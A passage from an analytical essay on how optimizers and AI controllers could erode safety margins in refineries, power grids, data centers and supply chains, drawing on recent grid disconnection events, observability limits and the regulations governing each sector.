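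Other loads stayed connected but made the power swing back and forth. *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads* (Yazdanpanah, 2025) reports two cases from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. One large load oscillated by about 40 MW on July 24, 2024, and on October 25 power swung by about 50 MW from peak to trough, 23 times a second.

*Understanding the Inception of 14.7 Hz Oscillations Emerging from a Data Center* (Mishra, 2025) describes a similar event in a part of Dominion's system with many data centers. The oscillation continued for two hours and then died away by itself. Operators had far more time than in the disconnections, but the extra time was little help without an understanding of the event. They were unable to respond proactively, and Mishra notes that operators and utilities were still learning what to analyze.

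AI training could cause another kind of oscillation. Large parts of a grid naturally swing against each other between 0.1 and 2 times a second. A training job whose power demand rose and fell every two seconds (0.5 times a second) would be within that range and could amplify the swing. NERC recommends studying such loads before they connect.

The largest disconnection in PJM's history came 11 weeks after the alert. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presents preliminary findings from PJM and Dominion. Part of a 230-kilovolt line pulled free of its fitting, apparently because poorly tightened bolts had caused overheating. Protection first opened the line at 7:56:09 a.m., and 24 seconds later 2,970 MW of load left the grid. The loss of so much demand raised the voltage, which led another 1,099 MW to leave 67 seconds after that. PJM and Dominion put the total at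 about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4% of the demand on PJM's system. (The two steps add up to somewhat more than the total, and the two organizations' timings differ slightly.)

In these events, protective controls disconnected the loads, using settings that people had chosen. The events are evidence about the system an AI controller would have to manage, not examples of AI mismanaging a grid. An optimizer could calculate every line flow correctly and still leave too little margin for a loss missing from its model.

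### Who can intervene, and what is there to fall back on?

After a change in heating, the products of a distillation column may take anywhere from tens of minutes to several hours to settle. A grid's frequency starts to change almost immediately. When demand disappears, the surplus power speeds up the generators, and at first the frequency rises at this rate:

rate of rise = f × surplus power / (2 × stored energy)

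Here f is the normal frequency, 60 hertz (Hz) in North America, and the stored energy is the kinetic energy of the spinning generators. In a hypothetical small grid with 200,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, a loss of 3,800 MW of demand would raise the frequency by 0.57 Hz per second, and it would reach 60.4 Hz in about 0.7 seconds if nothing slowed it. ERCOT uses 60.4 Hz as its limit for brief excursions because, according to NERC, not all generators can withstand 60.6 Hz. Automatic controls on the generators would slow the rise, but no person could act in time.

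The real eastern grid stores far more energy than the one in this example. NERC's standard requires generators there to keep running up to 60.5 Hz, and the grid's frequency peaked at only 60.092 Hz in July 2026.

| What happens | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Protection cuts off a faulty line (July 2024) | 0.04–0.07 seconds |
| First loss of load after the line opens (July 2026) | 24 seconds |
| Second loss after the first (July 2026) | 67 seconds |
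| MPC makes its next move in a refinery | About a minute |
| PJM brings its imbalance back within limits (July 2026) | 9 minutes |
| Data centers return to the grid (July 2026) | Up to 30 minutes |
| A distillation column settles after a change | Tens of minutes to hours |

People were too slow to prevent the first loss in July 2026, and had little more than a minute to prevent the second. They were still important to the recovery, in which PJM's operators quickly reduced generation and operator action helped to lower the voltage. But a large enough loss might have left them no time to act. NERC warns that a sudden loss of load above a certain size, which depends on the grid, can cause cascading outages within "cycles to seconds" (a cycle is a sixtieth of a second).

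This makes AspenTech's assurance that human operators will make the final decisions on grids less reassuring. An operator may have several minutes to review an AI system's plan for relieving an overloaded line. But the plan also determines how much margin the grid has when something fails, and by then it is too late to review the plan. An optimizer can therefore act slowly, with a person approving every move, and still leave the grid exposed to a fast event.

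Refineries have fast events too, such as the surge in the drum at Toledo. MPC is too slow to handle these events, so they need separate automatic protection. Grids also have fast protection, and it cleared the faults correctly in both Virginia events. But it was designed to isolate faulty equipment, not to keep data centers connected.

Operators who intervene also need a safe state to put the system in. In a refinery unit, they can stop the feed, remove the heat and lower the pressure, and the unit can then stay idle safely for weeks. Reaching that state can be dangerous, as the explosion during the shutdown at Superior showed. For data-center cooling, the usual fallback is to run the fans and chillers harder. As long as the equipment works, the main drawback is the extra electricity. If it fails, the owner can shut down the servers, which interrupts the service but protects the machines.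 Supply-chain planners can often repeat last week's orders until they work out what went wrong, but this works poorly for perishable goods or during an epidemic.

A grid as a whole has no comparable resting state. Stopping it causes a blackout, which is the failure operators are trying to prevent. Operators can cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest, but they must still match generation to the remaining demand from moment to moment.

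The events in Virginia also show that a safe state for one part of a system can endanger the whole. Switching to backup power protects a data center's computers, but when many sites switch together, the grid loses as much demand as a city uses. Their return can cause a second problem, because operators may have shut down generators to balance the first loss and then need them again. Shamseldein and colleagues therefore look for a predictable, coordinated return to normal demand as well as the ability to stay connected. An AI controller for a grid would need to model both the loss of demand and its return.

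### How far one failure can spread

A refinery accident usually damages only one site and its surroundings. Its other effects can reach further, as in the evacuation at Superior, or when a refinery that supplies much of a region's jet fuel shuts down. But an explosion in one refinery does not normally make equipment fail in another.

On a grid, a disturbance travels through the network itself. All the generators in the eastern grid run at essentially the same frequency, so the loss of load in Virginia affected generators many states away. Separate owners can also make a disturbance worse without communicating. In the North American blackout of 2003, owners had chosen protection settings that made sense for each generator, but together those settings took a large amount of generation off the grid at once. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a nonprofit that works on grid engineering,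 sees the same pattern emerging with large loads.

Software can link sites in ways that a map of the grid does not show. NERC describes data centers in different places that share one computing job. If a voltage dip interrupts the job at one site, demand can fall at all of them, including sites where the voltage never changed. NERC adds that this cause of falling demand is not yet well documented. A grid model that treated the sites as separate customers would miss this effect, however accurately it represented the wires.

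A shared control platform could spread a fault even further. In July 2024 a defective update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, by Microsoft's estimate. The fault reached computers on different grids and in different industries because they all ran the same software.

Shared software can change the worst case without changing the average number of failures. Suppose that in one group of 100 sites, each site has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year. In a second group of 100, all the sites run the same software, and there is a 1% chance each year that a fault in it stops them all.

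| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of site failures per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least 10 sites fail in the same year | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |

Emergency crews and spare equipment might be enough for a few separate failures a year, but probably not for 100 at once, especially if each site's backup plan relied on help from another site.

The difference also affects how much evidence a good record provides. Suppose the 100 sites run for ten years without a failure. If their faults are separate, they have accumulated 1,000 site-years, and by the 3/N rule used earlier the failure rate is unlikely to exceed about one in 333 per site-year. For a fault that would hit every site at once, the same record counts as only ten years, and the rate could be as high as 0.3 a year. Adding sites would lower that figure only if they gave the fault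 new ways to appear.

Because refinery units differ, engineers fit each control model to its own unit, so a mistake in one step test affects only that controller. Many refineries buy controllers from the same few vendors, however, and an error in a vendor's program could affect all of them. A company that ran hundreds of sites with one learned model would lose the protection of separate models, although it could regain some of it by updating a few sites at a time and keeping the old version ready on the rest.

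## Can anyone see how much margin is left?

Updating a few sites at a time protects the rest only if someone would notice that the updated sites were running with less margin. Observability is how well people can work out a system's true state, including its remaining margin, from its measurements. It can be poor even when every reading is accurate. Operators may know the temperature of the oil in a pipe to within a degree without knowing that corrosion has removed half of the pipe's wall, so they can't tell how close the pipe is to failing. If software runs the system, the reasons for its actions may also be hidden, and then nobody can tell whether it moved toward a limit because there was room or because a sensor was wrong.

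### What refinery instruments miss

A large refinery unit has hundreds of instruments, but some important quantities have no continuous measurement. One is the temperature at which 90% of a diesel stream has boiled off, which the product specification limits. A laboratory may measure it once a day and return the result hours later. Between samples, software estimates it from quantities that do have instruments, and engineers call the result an inferred measurement:

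estimate = a + b·(column temperature) + c·(pressure) + correction

The coefficients a, b and c come from past data. When a laboratory result arrives, the software changes the correction by only a fraction of the error, because the result can be wrong too.

Suppose the limit is 345°C, the estimate is 340°C and the laboratory measures 344°C. The margin appeared to be 5 degrees but was actually 1. If the software corrects half of the error, the new estimate is 342°C, and MPC still has 3 degrees to use although the laboratory result leaves only 1. Further samples will close the gap unless a change of crude oil shifts the error again.

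Slow damage is harder to follow. Inspectors measure a pipe's wall at chosen points, often years apart, and calculate:

remaining life = (present thickness − minimum safe thickness) / corrosion rate

Suppose a wall was 10.0 mm thick six years ago and is 8.8 mm now, with a safe minimum of 6.0 mm. It is losing 0.2 mm a year and, at that rate, has 14 years left. Under a common rule, the next inspection is due within half the remaining life, or seven years. If an optimizer then runs the unit hotter and the corrosion rate triples, the wall will reach its minimum in less than five years. The control room's ordinary instruments would show nothing wrong. The calculation also assumes that inspectors measured the thinnest spot, which they had not done at El Segundo.

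Even the readings that operators do have can be wrong or come too fast to use. At Texas City the level gauge was wrongly calibrated for the liquid in the tower, and at Toledo alarms arrived faster than anyone could deal with them. Refinery staff usually know a unit's present state much better than how close it is to failure. If most units stayed safe anyway, that was probably due more to cautious limits and separate shutdown systems than to operators seeing the danger clearly.

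### A margin that no meter shows

Grid operators have to calculate even the present state. Meters on the high-voltage network report flows, voltages and switch positions every few seconds, with small errors and occasional gaps. State estimation finds the set of voltages and angles that best fits all the readings together, by minimizing this sum:

Σ [(reading − value implied by the state) / typical meter error]²

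Suppose meters show 100 MW entering a substation on one line, and 60 and 43 MW leaving on two others. The outgoing readings total 103 MW, so at least one reading must be wrong. If the meters are equally accurate, the best fit changes each reading by 1 MW, to 101 in and 59 and 42 out. If the last meter had read 20, the mismatch would have been 20 MW, and the software would have flagged bad data. With only two of the three meters, the software could still calculate the third flow, but it could not detect an error in either reading.

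The next step is contingency analysis, which checks that the grid would survive the loss of any one major element, such as a line or a generator. Every few minutes, software removes each element from the model in turn and recalculates the flows. Here is the result for three identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW:

| Flow on each line now | Apparent room on each line | Flow on each remaining line if one fails | Within the limit? |
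|---|---|---|---|
| 60 MW | 40 MW | 90 MW | Yes |
| 66 MW | 34 MW | 99 MW | Just |
| 70 MW | 30 MW | 105 MW | No |

At 70 MW, each line's meter shows 30% to spare, yet the grid can't safely lose any line. Grid operators are ahead of refiners in checking for this kind of risk. MPC compares a unit's predicted path with its limits, but it doesn't normally test whether the unit would survive losing a pump.

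Contingency analysis still depends on a correct state, correct limits and a complete list of things that might fail. MISO, which oversaw the grid in much of the Midwest, had no effective state estimator for most of the afternoon of the 2003 blackout. Its model did not include a line outage, so the calculation could not match the readings. An analyst corrected the error but forgot to restart the automatic runs. At FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility central to the blackout, the alarm software had stopped without warning, and operators did not notice for more than an hour. One of the company's main lines then failed at less than half its rated load because it touched an overgrown tree. The rating on file no longer described the line's true limit. The Virginia disconnections later showed that the list of possible failures can also be incomplete.

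Operators know much less about the low-voltage networks that serve streets and small businesses. Utilities built these networks with few sensors because power flowed one way and demand was predictable. Household meters often send their readings too late for real-time use, and rooftop solar panels can hide demand. If a neighborhood uses 500 kW and its panels produce 300, the substation's meter shows only 200. If a voltage dip disconnects the panels, the substation suddenly has to supply the full 500.

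*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), notes that researchers have proposed filling such gaps with generative AI. A model trained on similar neighborhoods might estimate a missing flow well on an ordinary day. But because it bases the estimate on usual conditions, it is least reliable in unusual ones, when the operator most needs to know the margin. An optimizer that treated the estimate as a measurement could push the actual flow past its limit.

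### Large customers and separate firms

A data center's staff can see the temperature of the air entering the servers, the power each rack draws, the charge in the batteries and the jobs waiting to run. They also know the temperature limits fairly well, because manufacturers publish them. Uneven cooling can still mislead staff, because an average of 24°C may include one rack at 33°C. An optimizer that controls only the average will not protect that rack.

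The grid operator may have little more than the total power flowing into the site, and can't tell from that when a training job will pause or how many voltage dips will send the site to backup power. Stewart and colleagues add that a data center's demand follows its computing work, not the weather or the time of day, which forecasters have traditionally relied on. The data center's staff can measure the voltage at their own connection but can't tell from it how close the wider grid is to a limit.

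NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) warns that these loads can change too fast for a real-time response, so grid operators need to know beforehand how a site will behave. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that proposed NERC standards would cover computational loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. In November, NERC and PJM sent federal regulators separate proposals on such loads, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). Sites below 50 MW would fall outside the proposed NERC standards even if their combined load were large. Thirty sites of 40 MW each, for example, would together draw 1,200 MW, nearly as much load as stayed off the grid for hours in July 2024.

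In logistics, the margin is spread over firms that have reasons not to share data. A retailer that revealed its stock could weaken its position in negotiations, and competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other. Suppose five retailers can each call on 20 spare trucks under contract from the same haulage company, which has 30. Together the retailers count 100 trucks as their reserves. One retailer can use its reserve without trouble, but if two need theirs in the same week, they will be 10 trucks short.

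Carmakers discovered a shared dependence of this kind when the 2011 earthquake in Japan stopped the only factory making a glittering paint pigment. Several had to restrict orders for certain colors.

A planning system that serves one firm lacks the same information. It may cut a retailer's stock because the 20 trucks look like a cheap substitute. If the other four retailers' systems do the same, all five become more dependent on the same 30 trucks, and no single firm's data shows it.

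### Can an engineer check the controller's reasons?

Forbes and colleagues explain that engineers commonly describe each input's effect on an output with just three numbers. The gain is the size of the final effect, the delay is how long it takes to begin, and the time constant is how quickly it then develops:

change in output = gain × input change × (1 − e^(−(t − delay) / time constant))

Here t is the time since the input changed, and the formula applies once the delay has passed. Suppose a furnace model has a gain of 4 degrees for each extra 1% of fuel, a delay of one minute and a time constant of two minutes. Three minutes after a 1% increase, the model predicts a rise of 2.5 degrees, which is 63% of the final rise. Anyone who knows the furnace can judge whether that is plausible, and a gain with the wrong sign would be obvious. A more complex model might fit the data slightly better,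 but most users could not check its extra parameters by eye.

Checking the curves one by one does not check the whole controller. Suppose that raising either of two inputs by one unit raises output A by 1, while output B rises by 1 for the first input and 1.02 for the second. To raise B by 1 and keep A constant, the controller must raise the second input by 50 and lower the first by 50. If the second input's true effect on B is 0.98 instead of 1.02, the correct move is the opposite. Both versions of the curve would look reasonable. MPC packages can limit such moves, but engineers need a calculation to find the problem.

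A correct move can look like a mistake to operators. Forbes and colleagues describe a paper machine on which MPC adjusts two steam pressures to control moisture at two points. After a disturbance, one pressure reaches its limit. The controller then lets the first moisture reading fall below its target to bring the second closer to its own. Operators who are used to separate control loops may think the controller has overreacted. Forbes and colleagues recommend showing them the predicted path and highlighting the active limits. Those limits do explain the move, because MPC chooses its moves by minimizing a stated objective function within them.

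Many learned controllers come with no such explanation. A learned controller gets its behavior from training on data, and the simplest kind turns readings directly into moves. A small neural network with 50 inputs, two layers of 256 units and 10 outputs contains about 81,000 fitted numbers, none of which is a gain or a delay. An engineer can change one input in simulation and plot the response, much as in a step test, but the result applies only near the conditions tested. Setting each of the 50 inputs to either high or low already gives about a million billion combinations.

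Researchers disagree about how much they can learn by looking inside such networks. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, who helped develop the black-box view, now considers most neurons readable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes this. Their argument is about language models. Even if a controller's neurons are readable too, an operator would still need to know whether a particular move was safe.

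Engineers can avoid part of the difficulty by using the learned model only to predict and leaving the choice of moves to an optimizer with explicit limits. The prediction is still hard to check, but engineers can see which limits are active. Stewart and colleagues suggest matching the precautions to the consequences. They say autonomous grid protection may need a fallback and a manual mode, while software that writes customers' energy reports can run with less supervision.

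### Reconstructing a decision afterward

If a refinery has saved the readings, limits, settings and model behind an MPC move, an investigator can run the calculation again and get the same move. They can also correct a suspect reading and see whether the move changes. The same tests work on a fixed neural network if its owner kept the exact version. So a learned controller can be as easy to replay as MPC even when it is much harder to explain.

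Many other AI tools are also hard to replay. According to Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, this is because models can give different answers to the same input, and because the tools' behavior also depends on data, configurations and policies. A vendor may also change the model. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that an update can alter an AI tool's behavior without changing the configuration baseline that utilities keep under a NERC security standard, so a utility's own change process may never detect it. Ampyx is a consultancy with a commercial interest in the problem, but the risk exists wherever the model runs on a vendor's computers.

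In October 2026, an expert told the trade publication Utility Dive that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), which reports the remark, also says that uneven or unauditable outputs are limiting wider use. The expert's remark is one person's judgment, not a survey result. The uses Wilden names, such as forecasting demand and deciding which equipment to maintain first, do not involve direct control. They still affect margin, since a forecast that is too low can leave a grid with too little generation in reserve.

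New York's regulators now require utilities to report twice a year how they use AI and what kind of model is involved, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Regulators can use these reports to decide where to look after a failure, but to reconstruct it they would also need the readings, the model version and the operator's response.

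### Can AI reveal margin that people missed?

AI could also make margin easier to see, because some warning signs are too faint or too scattered for people to notice. Voltage is a good example. For a simple line feeding one load, the most power the line can deliver is E²/(2X), where E is the voltage at the sending end and X is the line's reactance. As the load approaches that maximum, its voltage falls faster and faster:

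| Load, as a share of the maximum | Voltage at the load, as a share of E |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 100% | 71% |

Real grids have equipment that props up the voltage, so the voltage can look almost normal until the grid is close to collapse. Software that combines precisely timed measurements from many places might detect the danger earlier. PES PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, written by a committee of power engineers, lists this as an emerging application. It also lists detecting high-impedance faults, such as a fallen line on dry ground that draws too little current to trip ordinary protection.

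Some field evidence supports this kind of monitoring. Engineers at Texas A&M University developed software that recognizes the electrical signatures of failing parts on local power lines. In trials with utilities, it detected intermittently arcing clamps and switches before they caused a lasting outage. The current was already flowing past the utilities' substations, but nobody had been examining its waveform closely enough. The trials support using AI to find hidden damage, a much narrower task than estimating a whole grid's margin.

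Other tools are meant to help operators cope with the information they already receive. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) describes an application that lets staff ask about grid alarms and operating data in ordinary language. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) argues that machine-learning recommendations can help operators make faster and better-informed decisions. A reliable summary could be valuable during an alarm flood like Toledo's, but if the tool is unreliable, it could hide the one alarm that mattered.

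Checking for rare dangers also produces many false alarms. Suppose software checks one quantity every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year, and ten of those checks fall at dangerous moments. If it catches 95% of the dangerous moments and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, it will produce about 110 false alarms for each real one. An operator could handle the resulting three or so false alarms a day, but the same error rates on 100 quantities would produce nearly 300 a day.

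Gathering the data may be harder than building the model. At a roundtable described by Stanford Bits & Watts, a university energy program, participants said that the AI model alone rarely holds utilities back. They pointed to data scattered across old systems, vendors' platforms and maintenance records.

Better monitoring can also show that a system has more margin than its operators thought. A power line's limit depends on how quickly it loses heat, and a fixed rating usually assumes hot weather and little wind. The current a line can carry rises with the square root of the net cooling, so 44% more cooling allows 20% more current. A utility that measures the wind can keep the extra capacity in reserve for surprises or sell it.

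## Who gains from thinner margins, who pays, and who enforces the limits?

Whether a utility sells that extra capacity or keeps it in reserve depends partly on who would bear the loss if the line failed. A company that profits from a thinner margin has a reason to limit how thin it gets if it also pays for the accident. If other people pay, the limit has to come from a rule, a contract or professional caution.

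### How much of the loss the owner bears

An owner who considers only money gains from thinning a margin when:

yearly gain > increase in the yearly chance of an accident × owner's loss

A refinery accident can cost the owner hundreds of millions of dollars. The CSB puts the property damage at Toledo, including loss of use, at about $597 million, and the explosion at Superior cost about $550 million. If a thinner margin earned the owner $3 million a year and an accident cost the owner $600 million, the owner would gain on average unless the change caused more than one extra accident every 200 years.

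A refinery accident also costs people other than the owner. After its explosion, the Torrance refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, and Oil & Gas Journal reports that higher gasoline prices cost California motorists an estimated $2.4 billion. Some of that money went to other refiners, so it was not all a loss to the economy. But a refiner doesn't normally have to compensate drivers for high prices. Adding the $2.4 billion to the owner's $600 million lowers the break-even point to one extra accident in 1,000 years. A change that caused one extra accident in 500 years would therefore be profitable for the owner but leave everyone taken together worse off.

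The accident at Torrance could have done much more harm outside the refinery. A large piece of debris narrowly missed a tank holding tens of thousands of pounds of highly toxic modified hydrofluoric acid. Fines do little to close the gap between the company's losses and the public's. After the Toledo accident, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed a penalty of $156,250, about 1/3,800 of the property damage.

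A data center that disconnects during a voltage dip is in nearly the opposite position, because it avoids most of its own loss by causing losses elsewhere. Suppose staying connected exposes a site to $2,000 of expected damage, while switching to batteries costs $500. The site will switch every time, even though the grid may then lose thousands of megawatts of demand at once. A charge of more than $1,500 for each unnecessary disconnection would lead the site to stay connected.

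Utilities and grid operators keep less of the gain from thinner margins than refiners do. Regulated utilities usually pass savings on fuel and purchased power to their customers, and PJM, which operates the grid but doesn't own it, is not run for profit. Customers also bear most of the loss in a blackout. The joint US–Canadian investigation of the 2003 blackout cited estimates that it cost the United States alone $4 billion to $10 billion.

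Large new customers make that division less even. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the utility National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to help free up connection capacity for large loads in New York. A data center gains a great deal by connecting sooner. If the capacity was truly idle, nobody loses, but if it was serving as a reserve, all customers in the area now have less protection.

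In logistics, the gain from holding less stock goes to the firm that no longer pays for it. A standard formula gives the most profitable amount to hold:

chance of meeting all demand = cost of a shortage / (cost of a shortage + cost of a surplus)

Suppose a drug wholesaler loses $5 of profit on each unit it is short and $1 on each unit left over. It should hold enough stock to meet all demand in 5/6, or 83%, of ordering periods. If harm to patients raises the true cost of each unit short to $99, that share rises to 99%. The software would work correctly in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from whose losses its owner set it to count.

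Sometimes a company cuts its own slack by shifting it to others. A large retailer can reduce its stock and charge suppliers for late deliveries, so the suppliers hold more stock to avoid the charges. The system as a whole may be no more fragile, but the suppliers pay for the retailer's saving.

### What a refinery must do before it starts a new controller

US refineries are subject to two federal safety programs. OSHA's process safety management standard, in force since 1992, protects workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) risk management program protects the surrounding community. Neither has special rules for optimizers. A third set of requirements comes from IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems. OSHA requires companies to follow good engineering practice and accepts IEC 61511 as such, although the standard is not itself a US law.

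| Source of the requirement | What it means for a new controller |
|---|---|
| OSHA: hazard analysis | The company must identify what could go wrong and which safeguards apply, and repeat the analysis at least every five years |
| OSHA: management of change | The company must review and authorize the change, update procedures and train the affected staff before startup |
| EPA risk management program | Much the same for high-hazard units, plus an assessment of the effects of a release outside the fence |
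| IEC 61511 | The company may claim little safety credit for the controller and must show that the shutdown system works without it |

The management-of-change requirement bears most directly on MPC. Before making a change, the company has to record the technical basis for it, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last and who approved it. The only exemption is for a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the original design specification, and a refinery's first MPC on a unit does not qualify.

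The review covers the installation much better than it covers later changes. The distillation column, for example, has an equipment limit of 38.5 and a working limit of 37.5. If the controller moves the setpoint from 35.5 to 37, the company would not usually need a new review, because the documented limits are unchanged. The margin can therefore shrink for years within those limits without triggering a review. A retrained version of a learned controller might also behave differently from the old one but still meet the same written specification, so a company could treat it as a replacement in kind and skip the review.

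OSHA's standard also leaves companies to set their own safe limits. ExxonMobil ran the Torrance cracker without setting them in advance, and the public learned of this only after the explosion. In March 2023 OSHA sent BP a letter of recommendations, which it does not enforce, warning that rotating operators among several jobs could reduce their expertise on each unit and weaken their response to an upset. That warning matters for any argument that relies on operators as a safeguard.

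The EPA program requires a company to plan for accidents, but BP's plan for Toledo shows how little a plan may achieve. BP filed it in 2018 and named overfilling as a major hazard in both the crude unit and the gas plant. Four years later, naphtha overflowed from the gas plant into the fuel-gas vessel, and two men died draining it. An optimizer would also leave much of such a plan unchanged, because the worst-case release depends mainly on how much the largest vessel holds, and running the unit closer to its limits doesn't change that.

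The EPA expanded the program's rules in 2017, repealed several major provisions in 2019 and expanded the rules again in 2024. The EPA says its latest proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published on February 24, would rescind or modify most of the 2024 changes to accident prevention, including those on safer technologies. According to the Office of Management and Budget, the EPA expects the proposal to save companies roughly $235–242 million a year, less than half the property damage from the Toledo accident alone.

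*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), an August summary by the law firm Spencer Fane, said the comment period had closed and a final rule was expected later that year. None seems to have appeared by early December. The EPA wants to bring its program closer to OSHA's, which includes management of change, so a new controller would probably still need a review under the final rule.

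IEC 61511 deals with an untrusted controller by refusing to rely on it. When engineers calculate how often the ordinary control system will cause a dangerous situation, they may not assume fewer than one failure per 100,000 hours unless they build the system to the safety standard:

0.00001 per hour × 8,760 hours = about 0.09 a year

That is one failure in roughly 11 years. A vendor whose product has run for a century without a dangerous fault can't use that history to justify a weaker shutdown system. The rule works as well for a neural network as for MPC, because people can assume a failure every 11 years without understanding the controller.

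Engineers still have to work out how an optimizer could fail. A failed basic control loop usually moves one valve, but an optimizer working from a bad measurement can move ten inputs at once, each within its permitted range. A hazard study that considers one failed loop at a time may miss that combination.

### Grid rules and the computing loads outside them

Grid companies work under stricter limits on margin than refiners, who choose their own margins and have to document them. NERC's mandatory standards set a minimum for grid companies, which must operate so that the grid would survive the loss of any single major element, and must check this at least every 30 minutes. If flows exceed a limit and the excess could lead to widespread outages, operators have at most 30 minutes to bring them back within it. Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

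These standards mostly govern results. A utility that let an AI system choose its line flows would still be responsible for meeting the same limits, and it would not need NERC's approval for the software. The main exception is cybersecurity. Utilities must follow a documented process when they change important control computers, though that process can miss the vendor updates that Ampyx Cyber warns about.

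Data centers have been outside this system because NERC's standards bind only companies on its register. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) explains that large loads were not registered when NERC published its voluntary guideline in May, so the standards did not require them to set up real-time communication with grid operators. That same month, NERC sent grid companies a Level 3 alert, which it intended as a stopgap while it prepared binding rules (NERC, 2026).

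The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then set a deadline for those rules. *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), the order FERC issued on July 16, said the problem needed more certainty than "voluntary timelines" could provide. FERC told NERC to file its first standards for computing loads by December 31, 2026, expected revised registration rules by the same date, and required a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027. NERC filed in November, but the rules will not take effect until FERC approves them.

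NERC narrowed the group it would cover. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) describes the first version, from April, which applied to sites of 20 MW or more connected at 60 kilovolts. By October the thresholds had risen to 50 MW and 100 kilovolts, so a 40 MW data center covered by the first version would no longer be covered.

Mali (2026), in *Reliability Compliance Update*, a presentation to a PJM committee, sets out what the drafts required in September. They created two kinds of registered company, the owner and the operator of a computing site, and three standards:

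| Draft standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| CLO-001 | Connection requirements, studies, commissioning, model data and "qualified changes" to a site |
| CLO-002 | Operating data, communication with grid operators and response to their instructions |
| CLO-003 | Coordination of protection settings, and recordings of disturbances |

The provision on qualified changes is the closest equivalent here to a refinery's management of change. If it covers a switch from cloud services to AI training, planners could learn of the new behavior before it affected the grid. A software update that changes how a site uses power would be a harder case, because there would be no new equipment to see.

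These drafts would do much to fix the lack of information behind the disconnections in Virginia, but they do less about the incentive to disconnect. Mali lists performance during disturbances as a separate, early-stage proposal, on which NERC took comments until September 24. A site could therefore report its dip counter accurately and still be under no national rule on how many dips it must stay connected through.

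Regional operators may act sooner. Three weeks after the loss of 3,800 MW in July, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* that PJM was considering its own ride-through standards. Savalia (2026) argued in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that mandatory ride-through rules would come soon, citing NERC's investigation of the similar event in 2024. PJM sent its own proposal on computing loads to FERC in November.

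Grid operators also filed plans that month for connecting large loads. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM wants to study new loads and new generators together in a single one-year review, while other operators concentrated on flexible demand, transparent costs and rules for customers that bring their own generating capacity. Such rules can make a data center pay for more of the capacity it uses, but they would not by themselves stop it from disconnecting within a second of a fault.

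### New York's audit, service contracts and supply chains

New York has begun with the utilities' own use of AI. A September 17 order gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to describe every AI system in their operations and disclose the policies that govern those systems. The state's Public Service Commission will compare the policies with commonly accepted frameworks for managing AI.

The order defines AI broadly, as machine-based systems that, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". An ordinary MPC fits this definition, so the audit could find optimizers that utilities have never thought of as AI. Utility Dive reports that the regulators' concerns include hallucinations, bias, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". That list omits thinner margins, which an optimizer can cause without having most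 of those faults. To detect them, the commission would have to ask how close to its limits each system runs and how that has changed since the software was installed.

The audit doesn't cover a private data center's cooling, where the main constraint is usually a contract. A service agreement might promise 99.99% availability, which allows about four minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If the operator misses the target, the customer typically gets a credit against the monthly fee. Suppose an outage costs a customer $200,000 and the credit is $5,000. An optimizer that weighs energy savings against only the credit will take far more risk than the customer would.

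Contracts like this also penalize failures but not near misses. A hall that spends the month one degree below its temperature limit earns the same fee as one that stays ten degrees below. Some agreements specify a temperature range, which gives the customer more protection, and a large customer can negotiate stronger terms. The utility is not a party to these contracts, but it can put its own requirements in the site's grid connection agreement. NERC's guideline recommends such requirements for monitoring and for reducing power swings.

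Logistics has no general regulator of spare capacity. Truck drivers have limits on their hours and warehouses have fire codes, but a firm may usually run its stock as low as it likes. There are exceptions for a few goods whose absence would hurt the public. US drug makers must warn the Food and Drug Administration about interruptions likely to cause a shortage of certain important medicines, though this rule doesn't require them to hold spare stock. Countries in the International Energy Agency that are net importers of oil must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, a margin that no company's optimizer can reduce.

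For most other goods, buyers enforce the limits through contracts and the threat of switching suppliers. This works fairly well when shortages are frequent and mild, since a retailer with empty shelves loses customers within weeks, but poorly when a rare shortage hits every supplier at once, because buyers then have no other supplier to switch to.

### Did refiners have a conservative engineering culture?

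A refinery's written limits work only if people keep to them, and supporters of the reassuring argument often credit a cautious engineering culture for this. Some of the history supports them. IEC 61511 is deliberately built on the assumption that ordinary controls will fail. After the Texas City explosion, ExxonMobil built a tool to assess the risk of overfilling and applied it to about 500 pressure vessels. It found that 30% of them, or about 150, needed some kind of mitigation. A careless company would not have looked, but those vessels had been running with too little protection.

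The same company later ran the Torrance cracker without preset safe limits. The first use of MPC was also incautious, because Cutler tried his untested theory on a working refinery during a strike.

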